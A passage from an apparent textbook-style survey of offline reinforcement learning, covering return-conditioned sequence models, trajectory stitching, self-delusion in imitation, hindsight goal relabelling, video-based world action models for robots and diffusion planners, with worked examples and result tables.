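Coverage can be a serious problem even in a deterministic environment. In another of their examples, the better first action leads to large rewards that the recorded policy rarely collected, and the worse one leads to smaller rewards that it collected often. Middling returns therefore point to the worse action. Only a return above H/2, where H is the number of steps in an episode, points to the better one, and such returns occur with probability at most 10^(−H/2). With twenty-step episodes, it would take about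 ten billion recorded episodes to see one. Dynamic programming needs only recordings of the individual steps, because it can calculate the value of a sequence of steps that was never recorded as a whole.

Their experiments fit this account. In one, a point moving on a plane earned 1 for each step in a goal region and lost 1 for each step in the ring around it. The recordings came from a random walk, which usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. The models did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal. Decision Transformer beat the value-based methods on a standard task in which a simulated hand handles a pen, when there were only 25 human demonstrations to learn from. The value-based methods improved when the dataset contained 5,000 expert episodes.

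The original experiments used Atari games and simulated running, which, as Paster and colleagues point out, are deterministic or nearly so. Lucky episodes can't mislead a model much in such environments, so the original results are a weak test of this problem.

### Joining parts of different episodes

The parts of a good plan may be spread over several recordings, none of which is good from start to finish. Researchers call combining these parts "trajectory stitching". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes difficulty with stitching as "the central limitation" of sequence models for decision-making.

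A counterexample from Brandfonbrener and colleagues can be retold as a journey. Some travellers start at home and walk to the station or the park with equal probability. Those who walk to the station then turn back and receive a return of 0. Other travellers start in a village, pass through the station and always take the train to the sea, receiving a return of 1. The best plan from home is to walk to the station and take the train, but nobody in the records did both.

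A value-based method finds this plan easily. Taking the train returns 1, so being at the station has a value of 1, and so does walking there from home. A return-conditioned model can't find the plan, because every recorded trip from home returned 0 and the model has no examples of what to do there when the target is 1. With a target of 0, it chooses to walk to the station half the time. No reward has arrived by then, so the target is still 0, and the model chooses coffee instead of the train.

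Resetting the target to 1 at the station would help a model that conditions only on the current location. It may not help Decision Transformer, which also conditions on how the traveller got there, because nobody in its data who started at home ever took the train. Resetting the target also requires already knowing that the station is worth 1.

A neural network might still generalise beyond its data, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world. In the easier version, the usual behaviour from the start led to places from which other recordings reached the goal. A simple network given only the current state did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. The researchers then added recordings in which the agent left the start in the wrong direction. The simple network, which had succeeded by copying the usual behaviour,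 failed as well.

Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks over a graph, and it produced shortest paths. This looks like a counterexample, but their program picked the highest possible return again at every node. When each move has only one possible outcome and the walks cover the graph well, the highest return from a node is its true value, so the program was in effect resetting the target to the right value at each step.

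### Repairs for luck

Schmidhuber's 2019 report already corrects for luck by using expected rewards as commands instead of the rewards actually received. If chance affects the next state as well as the reward, he estimates the expected totals with dynamic programming, which he says "essentially adopts central aspects of traditional DP-based RL". The correction therefore reintroduces value estimates.

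Paster and colleagues looked for a method closer to the original. They prove that a model can reliably achieve a target exactly when, given the earlier states and actions, knowing the target doesn't help predict the next state. A return of 5 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble paid off, but the label "this episode contains a gamble" passes because the decision-maker controls whether to gamble.

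Their method, ESPER, learns such labels. One network sorts the recorded episodes into groups, and another predicts each next state from the history and the group label. Training penalises the sorting network when its labels help with that prediction and rewards it when they help to predict the actions. ESPER then estimates the average return of each group and trains the policy on these averages instead of the actual returns. In the safe/risky problem, the ideal result is one group of safe episodes with an average of 1 and another of all the gambles, winning and losing, with an average of −2. Asking for a return of 1 then selects the safe action.

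| Task (best possible score 1) | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gamble | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, unreliable opponent | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain, since the paper's text reports its best average as 0.2. ESPER scores higher either way.

ESPER's averages are value estimates, so it gives up part of the original aim. But it still avoids bootstrapping, because it computes each average from complete episodes and never corrects one estimate with another. It needs a decent model of the dynamics, and its two competing networks are sensitive to training settings. It also can't stitch, because its averages cover only routes taken in the recorded episodes.

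*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also conditions only on what the agent can control. Its method guarantees that the policy achieves the return it is conditioned on, and it beats ordinary return-conditioning in highly random environments. The paper notes that stitching remains unsolved. The method also still needs values, because choosing which controllable future to condition on requires an estimate of the average return each one brings.

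### Putting values into the target

Stitching requires more than averaging over past episodes. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that add a learned value function. Q-learning Decision Transformer computes values by dynamic programming and uses them as targets. In the journey example, this would give "walk to the station" a target of 1 in the training data, even though every traveller who did so from home ended with 0. Other methods keep the return as the target and add a term to the training objective that favours actions with high estimated values. Both approaches reintroduce the bootstrapping that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid, but the sequence model still keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour.

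*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) uses values for a different reason. In a game against an opponent, a high recorded return may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier variant of Decision Transformer takes the worst case over the opponent's moves but still treats chance events as if the player could choose them. In one of the paper's games, two of the player's moves always return 8. After a third move, the opponent's best reply leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 5 and with probability 0.1 to a state worth 15. The third move is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, but the earlier variant overrates it because of the rare 15. The new method averages over the chance events by bootstrapping, then trains the transformer on the resulting values. It had the best worst-case results across five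 small artificial games. The training data covered every possible course of play, so these results are little evidence of how the method performs when data are sparse.

Bai and colleagues add safety limits by giving the model a target for total cost as well as one for return. They prove a bound of the same form as Brandfonbrener and colleagues', where α is now the probability that a recorded episode hits both targets. Users want a high return and a low cost, but few recorded episodes may have both, and the model can then miss either target, including the safety limit. To address this, Bai and colleagues add an explicit penalty for cost, give more weight to good episodes, and use a learned value function.

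Predicting actions from the plain return, without a value function, remains competitive where the method's conditions hold. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, take this approach but merge the return into the state token, which shortens the sequence by a third and should cut computing time to about four-ninths of the original. On recordings that mix medium and expert performance, their model scored between 94 and 111 on three simulated running tasks, slightly better than the original Decision Transformer and CQL. They warn that performance suffers if the target return is too high or too low, so the user still has to find a good one.

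*DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni et al., 2026) removes the return target. Its network predicts a compressed representation of the future from the past and uses it to guide the next action, so it can be pre-trained on recordings without rewards. Pre-training alone does not steer the policy toward good futures, because the network learns to predict what usually follows and to imitate the recorded actions. A later stage does this by adjusting the policy with a value function learned for the new task.

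### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

All these repairs assume that the records include whatever the original decision-maker knew. If they don't, even plain imitation can go wrong. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call the resulting error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Recordings of the expert show the choice and the contents, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability one half. Suppose an agent now uses the model to choose a box, and the model happens to output box 1. In the recordings, a choice of box 1 always meant that the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have made the same prediction for box 2. The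 true probability is one half, because the agent chose without knowing where the prize was.

Over several steps, the error can prevent the agent from learning. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and there is a drug for each. The right drug helps on a given day with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with probability 0.25. A doctor who has seen the test results prescribes the right drug nine times in ten. An imitator has learned from the prescriptions and their effects but has never seen any test results.

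Write θ for the disease, a for the prescription and o for the effect. If the imitator treats its own prescription as evidence, it computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the mistake. A doctor's prescription is evidence about the disease because the doctor has seen the results, but the imitator's own prescription is not. Treating the action as an intervention removes that factor:

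P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the imitator prescribes drug A, it fails, and the imitator prescribes it again with the same result. The two calculations give these probabilities for disease A:

| Stage | Own action as evidence | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before any treatment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After prescribing drug A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After drug A fails | 0.75 | 0.25 |
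| After a second dose of drug A fails | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the left-hand column, the imitator is more confident of disease A after the drug fails twice than after it fails once, because each prescription multiplies the odds of disease A by nine and each failure only divides them by three. After the first failure, this imitator prescribes drug A again with probability 0.70. With the intervention rule, the probability is 0.30, so the imitator usually tries the other drug.

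Ortega and colleagues ran a similar test with five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25, and the expert being imitated chose the best arm 60 per cent of the time. They ran each rule three times for twenty rounds. Under conditioning, the agent chose the same bad arm nineteen times in one run and won only five rounds, kept returning to a different bad arm in another, and found the best arm in the third. In all three runs with interventions, the agent explored at first and then mostly played the best arm. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the calculation predicts this pattern. The intervention rule is Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true.

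Decision Transformer can make the same error because its input includes its own past actions. Chen and colleagues found that its Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when its input was limited to the current step. They suggest that a longer history helps the network identify which policy produced the actions. That inference is sound for recorded actions, but at run time the network itself has produced them.

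The target return can mislead in the same way. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action, so conditioning on it can give false information about hidden facts. If the gambler's secret tips are always right, the gambler bets on the 30 per cent of days when the gamble will win and plays safe on the others, so every recorded gamble returns 5. A newcomer without the tips who sets the target return to 5 will gamble every day and lose 2 on average.

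ESPER would not help, because the gamble always wins in these records, so knowing the return does not improve a prediction of whether it wins. ESPER would put the gambles in a group with an average return of 5, and a value-based method would make the same mistake. Paster and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the decision-maker can see the full state, and the record leaves out the tip.

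If the expert is available during training, they can help solve this problem. The agent acts, the expert then reveals what they would have done in that situation, and training moves the agent's prediction towards the expert's answer. The history still contains the agent's own actions, so the network learns not to treat them as evidence about hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching.

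They also apply the argument to language models, whose earlier output becomes part of the text they continue. In their imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, agrees when the customer says the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. The problem is small when the observations clearly reveal the hidden fact. If the patient's notes included the test results, the imitator's own prescription could add no information to them.

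Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only a fixed set of recordings is available. Once the agent's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer shows what would have happened after the agent's choice. Switching to another recording that begins with the agent's choice doesn't work either, since the expert may have made that choice because the hidden facts were different. A larger dataset doesn't solve this, so the designer has to add assumptions about what the expert might have known.

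## Reaching goals by relabelled experience and inverse dynamics

An agent that learns from its own recordings does not have to guess what an expert knew, but it starts out incompetent, so its early recordings contain few successes to copy. Hindsight relabelling deals with this shortage by changing the goal after the episode ends. If a robot sets out for the bedroom and ends up in the kitchen, it can store the episode as a demonstration of how to reach the kitchen.

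### Two uses for a missed goal

The idea dates from work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) made it popular in deep reinforcement learning. The policy takes a goal as an extra input, and the usual reward is 0 when the agent reaches the goal and −1 otherwise. A robot that never finds the bedroom gets −1 at every step, so it cannot tell good actions from bad ones. If the robot ended up in the kitchen, the method replays the episode as if the kitchen had been the goal and recalculates the rewards. The last step now earns 0, and a value function can pass that information back to earlier steps.

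Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues dropped the value function in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019). Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), trains a network to copy the actions in relabelled episodes as if an expert had produced them. Any state in an episode can serve as the goal for any earlier state, so one episode provides many examples, as in Schmidhuber's method. The agent then tries new goals with the improved policy, relabels the new episodes and trains again on everything it has collected.

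The network also receives the number of steps remaining. If a robot wandered for twenty steps before reaching the kitchen, its path shows how to get there in twenty steps, which is little help when only five remain. The GCSL objective depends only on whether the agent is at the goal when time runs out, so arriving early earns no extra reward.

In a deterministic environment, exact imitation is enough to reach the goal, provided the recordings cover every action in every situation. The network gives positive probability only to actions that, somewhere in the data, led to the goal in the time remaining, so the action it picks at each step leaves the goal within reach. If the learned action probabilities are off by at most ε in every situation, the chance of success falls short of the best possible by less than ε times the number of steps. With an ε of 0.001 and 50 steps, the shortfall is less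 than 0.05.

The guarantee does not hold in environments with chance events. If the robot slips on a wet floor and slides into the kitchen, relabelling treats the slip as a demonstration of how to reach the kitchen, just as return-conditioning treats a lucky bet as a good decision.

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that value learning did better than imitation when both used relabelled data. They point out that a recorded action is certain to be right only for reaching the next state. It may be a detour on the way to later states, which matters because they wanted the agent to arrive quickly. Adding imitation to value learning made the results worse, unless the agent imitated only the actions that brought it closer to the goal according to the value function.

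### An inverse dynamics model over many steps

An inverse dynamics model takes two observations and infers the action that led from the first to the second. GCSL learns the same kind of model with a longer gap between the observations. If β is the policy that produced the recordings and h is the number of steps remaining, the network learns

P(a | s, goal after h steps) ∝ β(a | s) × P(goal after h steps | s, a)

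When h is 1, physics often determines the action. If a robot's arm moves a centimetre to the left between two frames, perhaps only one command could have moved it that way, and it doesn't matter whose recording it was. Over twenty steps, many first moves can lead to the same destination, and the network divides its probability among them according to how often the recorded agent made each move and then arrived. The second factor also depends on β, since the recorded agent chose all the later actions too, so the network's prediction depends more on that agent's habits as the gap gets longer.

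### Averaging, then improving

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that the second factor is a Q-function. A Q-function gives the expected future reward for taking an action and then following some policy, and here the reward is for being at the goal. In the paper's version, the time at which the agent must be at the goal is random, with earlier times more likely. A network trained only to imitate therefore learns past behaviour reweighted by this Q-function.

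Reweighting by value cannot make β worse, which is close to Russo's result that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. But β describes what the agent did in each state regardless of the goal it was pursuing at the time. Write e for a task and β(a | s, e) for the agent's earlier policy on that task. One round of relabelling and imitation then amounts to two steps:

averaging: β(a | s) = ∑ P(e | s) β(a | s, e)

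improvement: π(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s) × Q(s, a, e)

The averaging step can lower reward by more than the reweighting step raises it. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with one state, a continuous range of actions and two equally common tasks. The agent starts with a different policy for each task. Averaging merges these into one policy, and reweighting by reward only partly separates them again, so the final policies earn about 13 per cent less reward than the original ones.

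To calculate the loss in a simple case, suppose a robot throws parcels into two bins. A throw to the left lands in the left bin with probability 0.6, in the right bin with probability 0.3, and on the floor otherwise. For a throw to the right, the two bin probabilities are swapped. The robot already throws towards the requested bin nine times in ten, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. If requests for the two bins are equally common, the averaged policy throws each way half the time. Reweighting then gives the correct throw a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67, and the success rate falls to 0.50, a relative loss of 12 per cent.

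Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse every time. This happens to the parcel robot if nine requests in ten are for the left bin:

| Rounds of relabelling and imitation | Success when asked for the left bin | Success when asked for the right bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| In the limit | 0.60 | 0.30 |

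Eventually the robot throws left whatever the request. This failure depends on chance, because if every throw landed in the bin it was aimed at, one round of reweighting would eliminate the wrong throw. Eysenbach and colleagues found a similar failure in a navigation task where they requested one of two goals nine times as often as the other. Relabelled imitation learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one.

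Their correction removes the averaging. A second network learns to imitate the agent's behaviour without knowing the goal, which gives an estimate π_N(a | s) of the averaged policy. Dividing the goal-conditioned policy by this estimate leaves something proportional to Q, which then reweights the agent's earlier policy for the task:

new policy(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s)

For the parcel robot, one corrected round raises the probability of the right throw from 0.90 to 0.95 and the success rate from 0.57 to 0.58, however common each request is. Further rounds approach the best possible rate of 0.6. The proof that the method converges in general also requires discarding relabelled episodes that the policies for the old and new goals would have produced with very different probabilities. The main experiments did not include this step.

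The correction improved the median result by only 3 per cent on the benchmark tasks from the GCSL paper. The gain was 149 per cent when most of the recorded actions were poor, and 62 per cent when the goals came from a narrow part of the usual range. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the standard benchmarks may have been accidentally easy because their data are spread fairly evenly.

If the user cares about only one outcome, a simpler remedy is to request that outcome every time. The procedure then has nothing to average over and becomes a form of expectation–maximisation, as in Toussaint and Storkey's work. With exact updates, it reaches the optimal policy.

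### Learning from the failure as well

Relabelling also discards the fact that the agent missed its original goal. A robot that tends to drift right collects accurate demonstrations of reaching places on the right, copies them and keeps drifting. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses each episode twice. It first treats the actions as correct for the states they reached, as usual. It then compares the final state with the original goal, and if the two are far apart, training lowers the estimated chance that those actions lead to that goal. Earlier actions get less weight, since a later mistake may have caused the failure.

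This requires a way to tell whether two states are close. Straight-line distance can be misleading because two points on opposite sides of a wall may be a long walk apart. Zhang and colleagues train another network to estimate closeness based on whether states occur within a few steps of each other in the recordings.

In one test, each agent first learned to move right regardless of its goal. GCSL and a version of Hindsight Experience Replay never recovered from this bias, while the new method came close to its normal performance. In another test, an agent that learned from both relabelled successes and its original goals did best. An agent that learned only from relabelled successes got stuck, and one that learned only from its original goals improved slowly.

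This method's main network estimates the probability that an action will lead to a goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. That estimate is a value, even though the method has no external reward. Like ESPER's averages, it comes from the results of complete episodes, without bootstrapping.

### From generated video to robot actions

A goal-conditioned policy determines both where the robot should go next and how to move it there. Some roboticists have separated these tasks, an approach that *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) traces to work by Yilun Du and colleagues in 2023. Their system, UniPi, generates a video of a robot carrying out a text instruction, and an inverse dynamics model then infers the actions from the frames. Only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings of a robot's actions, so the video model can learn from footage without motor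 commands.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, combine the two in a single network with 14 billion parameters. Their system, DreamZero, which NVIDIA introduced in February 2026, started as a video model trained on footage from the web. They then trained it on about 500 hours of recordings in which people remotely operated a two-armed robot in homes, shops, offices and other places. They call it a world action model, because it predicts both frames and actions:

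P(future frames, actions | past frames, instruction, joint positions)

= P(future frames | past frames, instruction, joint positions)

× P(actions | past and future frames, joint positions)

The first factor is video prediction and the second is inverse dynamics. Only the first includes the instruction. DreamZero learns both factors together and generates frames and actions jointly by diffusion, which turns random noise into data in small steps.

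Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds of movement. While the robot carries out the predicted actions, the network computes the next batch. DreamZero then replaces the frames it predicted with real camera images before it continues, because a video model that keeps building on its own output accumulates errors. Early versions took 5.7 seconds to make each prediction. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven predictions a second, with two high-end processors.

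They compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands and usually start from a model trained on still images and text. The tests took place in new surroundings with new objects, and scores give partial credit for incomplete tasks:

| Test | DreamZero | Best vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% |
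| Two-armed robot, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One-armed robot, new tasks | 49% | 33% |

The new tasks for the two-armed robot included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. The baselines in the first two rows had already learned from thousands of hours of other robot data, so DreamZero's lead did not come from more robot experience. DreamZero still fully completed only 22.5 per cent of its attempts in the one-armed test, compared with 12.5 per cent for the best baseline.

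Another experiment improved the video factor without any new action data. Ye and colleagues recorded nine of the new tasks, either with a different robot (20 minutes of video) or with people (12 minutes), and trained only DreamZero's video prediction on the recordings. Its average score on those tasks rose from 38.3 per cent to 55.4 per cent with the robot videos and to 54.3 per cent with the human ones. We would expect such a gain from the factorisation, since the network could learn what each task looks like from the videos and had already learned to control the robot's arms. However, the standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

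### Whether a robot can carry out the video

Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began in the video, and that the robot carried out whatever movement the video showed. A realistic video can also show something the robot cannot do. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the executability gap in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*. Human raters judged that 68.1 per cent of the initial model's videos were plausible and showed a completed task. When a simulated robot carried out actions decoded from the model's videos, it succeeded 45.8 per cent of the time. The two figures come from different trials of the same 21 tasks.

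To narrow the gap, they used the inverse dynamics model as a critic. It decodes the actions from each generated video, and the video model gets a lower reward if those actions are jerky or exceed the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. After this training, raters approved 83.8 per cent of the videos, and the robot succeeded in 52.3 per cent of attempts. The videos improved more than the robot's success rate, probably because the reward covers only the quality of movement. A video in which the robot barely moves, or reaches smoothly past the mug, gets almost no penalty.

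Later work tests generated videos by having a robot carry out the actions they show. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) converts generated videos of human hands or robots into robot actions and checks in simulation whether the actions complete each step of a task. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026) does this on a physical robot, after reconstructing the scene and the objects' motion from the video.

Generated videos can also train a separate policy, and filtering them again matters. In *VeriTouch*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated video together with touch-sensor readings and used an inverse dynamics model to add the actions. Four policies trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in an average of 19.4 per cent of attempts across five tasks, such as picking up an egg. Adding an equal number of unfiltered generated demonstrations raised this to 22.9 per cent. The success rate was 33.8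 per cent when the researchers first removed demonstrations with implausible movement or touch readings that did not match the visible contact.

### Where the goal enters and what does the planning

In GCSL the goal is an input to the inverse model, which has to determine the route. In DreamZero's factorisation the goal affects only the video, and once the next 1.6 seconds of frames are fixed, the inverse model has little left to determine. This is how the design is meant to work, but a jointly trained network could also use the instruction when it generates actions. Still, the close match between videos and movements, including in failures, suggests that the video determines the important choices.

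Ye and colleagues call video prediction "an implicit visual planner". They contrast it with world models that predict the result of a given action and need a separate search to find a good action. DreamZero generates one future and the actions that go with it, without comparing it with other futures that might be better or more likely to work.

DreamZero usually generates a useful future because the people who operated the robot in its training data were trying to carry out the instruction. A likely continuation of "fold the shirt" is therefore a video in which the shirt gets folded. By Yu's result, if DreamZero learned both factors perfectly from the recordings, it would on average act as the operators did. Its ability to do new tasks must come from generalisation, helped by web videos of people who also had goals. On this account, the people in the recordings did much of the planning.

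This makes DreamZero vulnerable to the same optimism as other models that condition on success. Replacing predicted frames with real ones lets the robot react after a failure, but the next prediction can be just as optimistic.

It is also unclear whether the robot needs to generate a future at all. *Fast-WAM* (2026) trains the network to predict video but skips that step when the robot is running, so the network goes straight from current images to actions. It performed nearly as well as versions that generate the future first, whereas removing video prediction from training reduced performance much more. DreamZero has a faster variant that picks actions while its predicted video is still mostly noise. This variant scored 74 per cent on a table-clearing task, compared with 83 per cent for the slower version.

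If those results hold up, the main benefit of predicting video is what the network learns during training. The inference is then amortised, in Millidge and colleagues' terms, and the robot follows a learned policy instead of planning for each new situation. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* calls the question still contested and cites work in which generating the future made robots more robust to changes in their surroundings. *GlanceWAM* (2026) objects that a policy without generated frames has no explicit visual target. Its own system generates frames separately, so the robot never has to wait for them.

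A system can also compare futures explicitly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes one model that can either generate video and actions together or simulate the results of several candidate actions. Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, use a single video model in two ways by changing which part of the video they reveal. If they show it the robot's movement, it predicts what happens to the objects, and if they show it an object's desired movement, it generates a robot that produces that movement. Although they trained the model only for the first use, a robot relying on the second moved a mug from a coffee machine to a table in 18 of 20 attempts. A separate inverse dynamics model supplied the motor commands.

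These are the two ways to get a plan from a predictor, comparing actions and conditioning on a result, and both use the same trained network. To compare actions, Alzayer and colleagues had an existing policy propose ten action sequences, simulated each one with the video model, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, to pick the best. Success rates rose with the number of candidates. The video model predicted the consequences of each sequence, but the goal was specified in the instructions to Gemini.

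The generated futures were useful but too optimistic. Across policies and tasks, success rates in the generated videos correlated almost perfectly with those in the simulator (0.98) but were consistently higher. Alzayer and colleagues also caution that their model learns correlations between movements and results, which need not be causal. In recordings by skilled operators, a hand closing around a mug is usually followed by a successful grasp, so a model could learn to predict success from that movement even when the grip is poor. Overrating every candidate by the same amount would not change which one the judge picks, but if poor grips are overrated more than good ones, it may pick the wrong sequence. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) therefore measures separately how much a robot could gain from the best available candidate and how much of that gain it recovers by scoring the generated futures.

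## Diffuser: planning by guided sampling of whole trajectories

Diffuser uses a score to steer each trajectory while the model is still generating it, whereas the video systems that compared futures scored each one only after it was finished. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, wanted a model for which "sampling from the model and planning with it become nearly identical". They were responding to the problem that conventional planners, when searching a learned world model for the best actions, often exploit the model's errors and produce plans that work only inside the model.

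### From noise to a plan

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise. Diffuser's data are stretches of recorded episodes, laid out as tables with one column per time step. Each column holds a state and an action. For each training example, the program takes a recorded trajectory τ, picks a noise level, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

noisy trajectory = a × τ + b × ε

At the lowest noise levels, a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, so the noise barely changes the trajectory. At the highest level, almost none of the original trajectory remains. The network receives the noisy trajectory and the noise level, and training reduces the squared error of its estimate of ε.

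Many clean trajectories could have produced the same noisy one, so the best estimate of the added noise is an average over those possibilities. Up to a known scale factor, the negative of this noise estimate is the gradient of the log probability density of noisy trajectories. Small changes in the direction of this gradient would make the trajectory more typical of the recordings.

Diffuser starts a plan as pure noise, then repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Janner and colleagues used 20 of these steps for simulated running and 100 for stacking blocks. If half the recorded routes pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the network's early estimates lie between the two. As the noise falls, the sample settles on one side. A single plan therefore avoids the mode averaging that can send an MPPI controller into an obstacle.

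Diffuser revises every time step of the plan at once, because the best next move depends on where the plan is going. In each pass, the network corrects each time step using only its neighbours, but over many passes the whole plan becomes consistent. This also gives Diffuser some ability to stitch training paths together. After training only on straight paths, it generated V-shaped routes by joining two paths where they crossed.

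### Steering the samples

Janner and colleagues take their target from Levine's optimality variables:

target(τ) ∝ p(τ) × exp(return of τ)

Here p(τ) is the diffusion model's distribution, which includes the habits of whoever acted in the recordings. A separate network J learns to predict the return from a noisy trajectory. At each denoising step, the program computes

next version = μ + αΣ∇J(μ) + fresh noise

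where μ is the slightly cleaner trajectory that the diffusion model proposes, Σ is the variance of the fresh noise, and α sets the strength of the guidance. The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which small changes to the states and actions would raise the predicted return most quickly. This is guided sampling. One diffusion model can serve many tasks, since only J has to change.

At every denoising step, the program also overwrites the first state of the plan with the robot's actual state, so that the plan starts from there. The robot carries out the first action, observes the new state, and plans again. To save time, the program can add some noise to the previous plan and denoise it instead of starting from pure noise. In one running task, this cut the number of denoising steps to a tenth with little loss of performance.

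If the task is to reach a particular place, the program fixes the last state as well as the first, and the model fills in everything between them without a reward gradient. Image editors use the same technique, called inpainting, to fill a hole in a photograph.

The 2022 results were strongest on long routes and changing goals:

| Test | Diffuser | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, same goal every time | 119.5 | 47.0 |
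| Mazes, new goal each episode | 129.4 | 21.5 |
| Block stacking | 54.4 | 8.1 |
| Simulated running and hopping | 77.5 | 78.9 |

A score of 100 means expert performance in the maze and running tasks, and a perfect stack in the block tasks. MPPI scored 21.5 even though it had the true dynamics of the maze, because random variations on a plan rarely reach a goal hundreds of steps away.

The recordings already contained part of the solution to each problem. In the mazes, they came from a controller travelling between random locations, so a typical path between two points was already a sensible route. In one of the three stacking tasks, Diffuser used no guidance and scored 58.7 by generating what the demonstrator would probably do next. Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside planners such as MPPI, but these planners did no better than acting at random.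 They concluded that Diffuser succeeded because it combined modelling with planning, since better predictions alone would have helped MPPI too.

### Why the samples miss their target

Diffuser's guidance is only approximately right, as Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Let q(x) be the density of a noisy trajectory x under the ordinary diffusion model. If we drew clean trajectories from the target distribution and added the same noise, the density of x would be proportional to

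q(x) × E[exp(return) | x]

where the average is over the clean trajectories that x might have come from. The correct guidance is therefore the gradient of log E[exp(return) | x]. Because J learns by squared error, it estimates E[return | x] instead, which is usually smaller.

Suppose one noisy plan will turn into a clean plan with a return of either 4 or 0, with equal probability, and another will certainly turn into one with a return of 3. Their average returns are 2 and 3, so J is higher for the second. The correct values are log[(exp(4) + 1)/2] = 3.33 and 3, so the first should be higher. If the two noisy plans are equally likely without guidance, the first should have a probability of 0.58 under the target, but using average returns gives it 0.27. The correct value is the same kind of quantity as Todorov's desirability, with denoising steps in place of time steps.

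Lu, Chen and colleagues train a network whose gradient is exactly the guidance needed, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. They take a batch of clean samples and give each a share in proportion to exp(β × score), where β sets the strength of the guidance. With β = 1, two samples that score 4 and 0 get shares of 0.98 and 0.02. They then add noise to the samples and train the network to predict the shares from the noisy versions.

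In the same comparison, their method averaged 86.6 on the running tasks and Diffuser averaged 75.3. The gap can't be credited to exact guidance alone, because their method also generates single actions instead of trajectories and scores them with a learned Q-function.

### Good luck inside the plan

Even with exact guidance, a trajectory model can produce plans that depend on good luck. Diffuser generates states along with actions, so its samples include the results of chance events. Sampling exactly from the guided distribution would make favorable results too likely, to the same degree as exact conditioning on exp(reward). Janner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming deterministic dynamics.

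The single-action method of Lu, Chen and colleagues doesn't have this fault. Its target is

π(a | s) ∝ β-weighted score × recorded habit = exp(βQ(s, a)) × μ(a | s)

where μ is now the policy that produced the recordings. Like Levine's corrected version, it averages over luck before taking the exponential, so it favours the safe action. The price is a learned value function, with the bootstrapping that Diffuser had avoided.

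Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, avoids both the value function and the reward gradient. It generates only states, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the action that leads from the first state to the next. During training, the network sometimes receives the return of the trajectory and sometimes receives a blank. At run time, the program uses both estimates of the noise:

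estimate without return + ω × (estimate with return − estimate without return)

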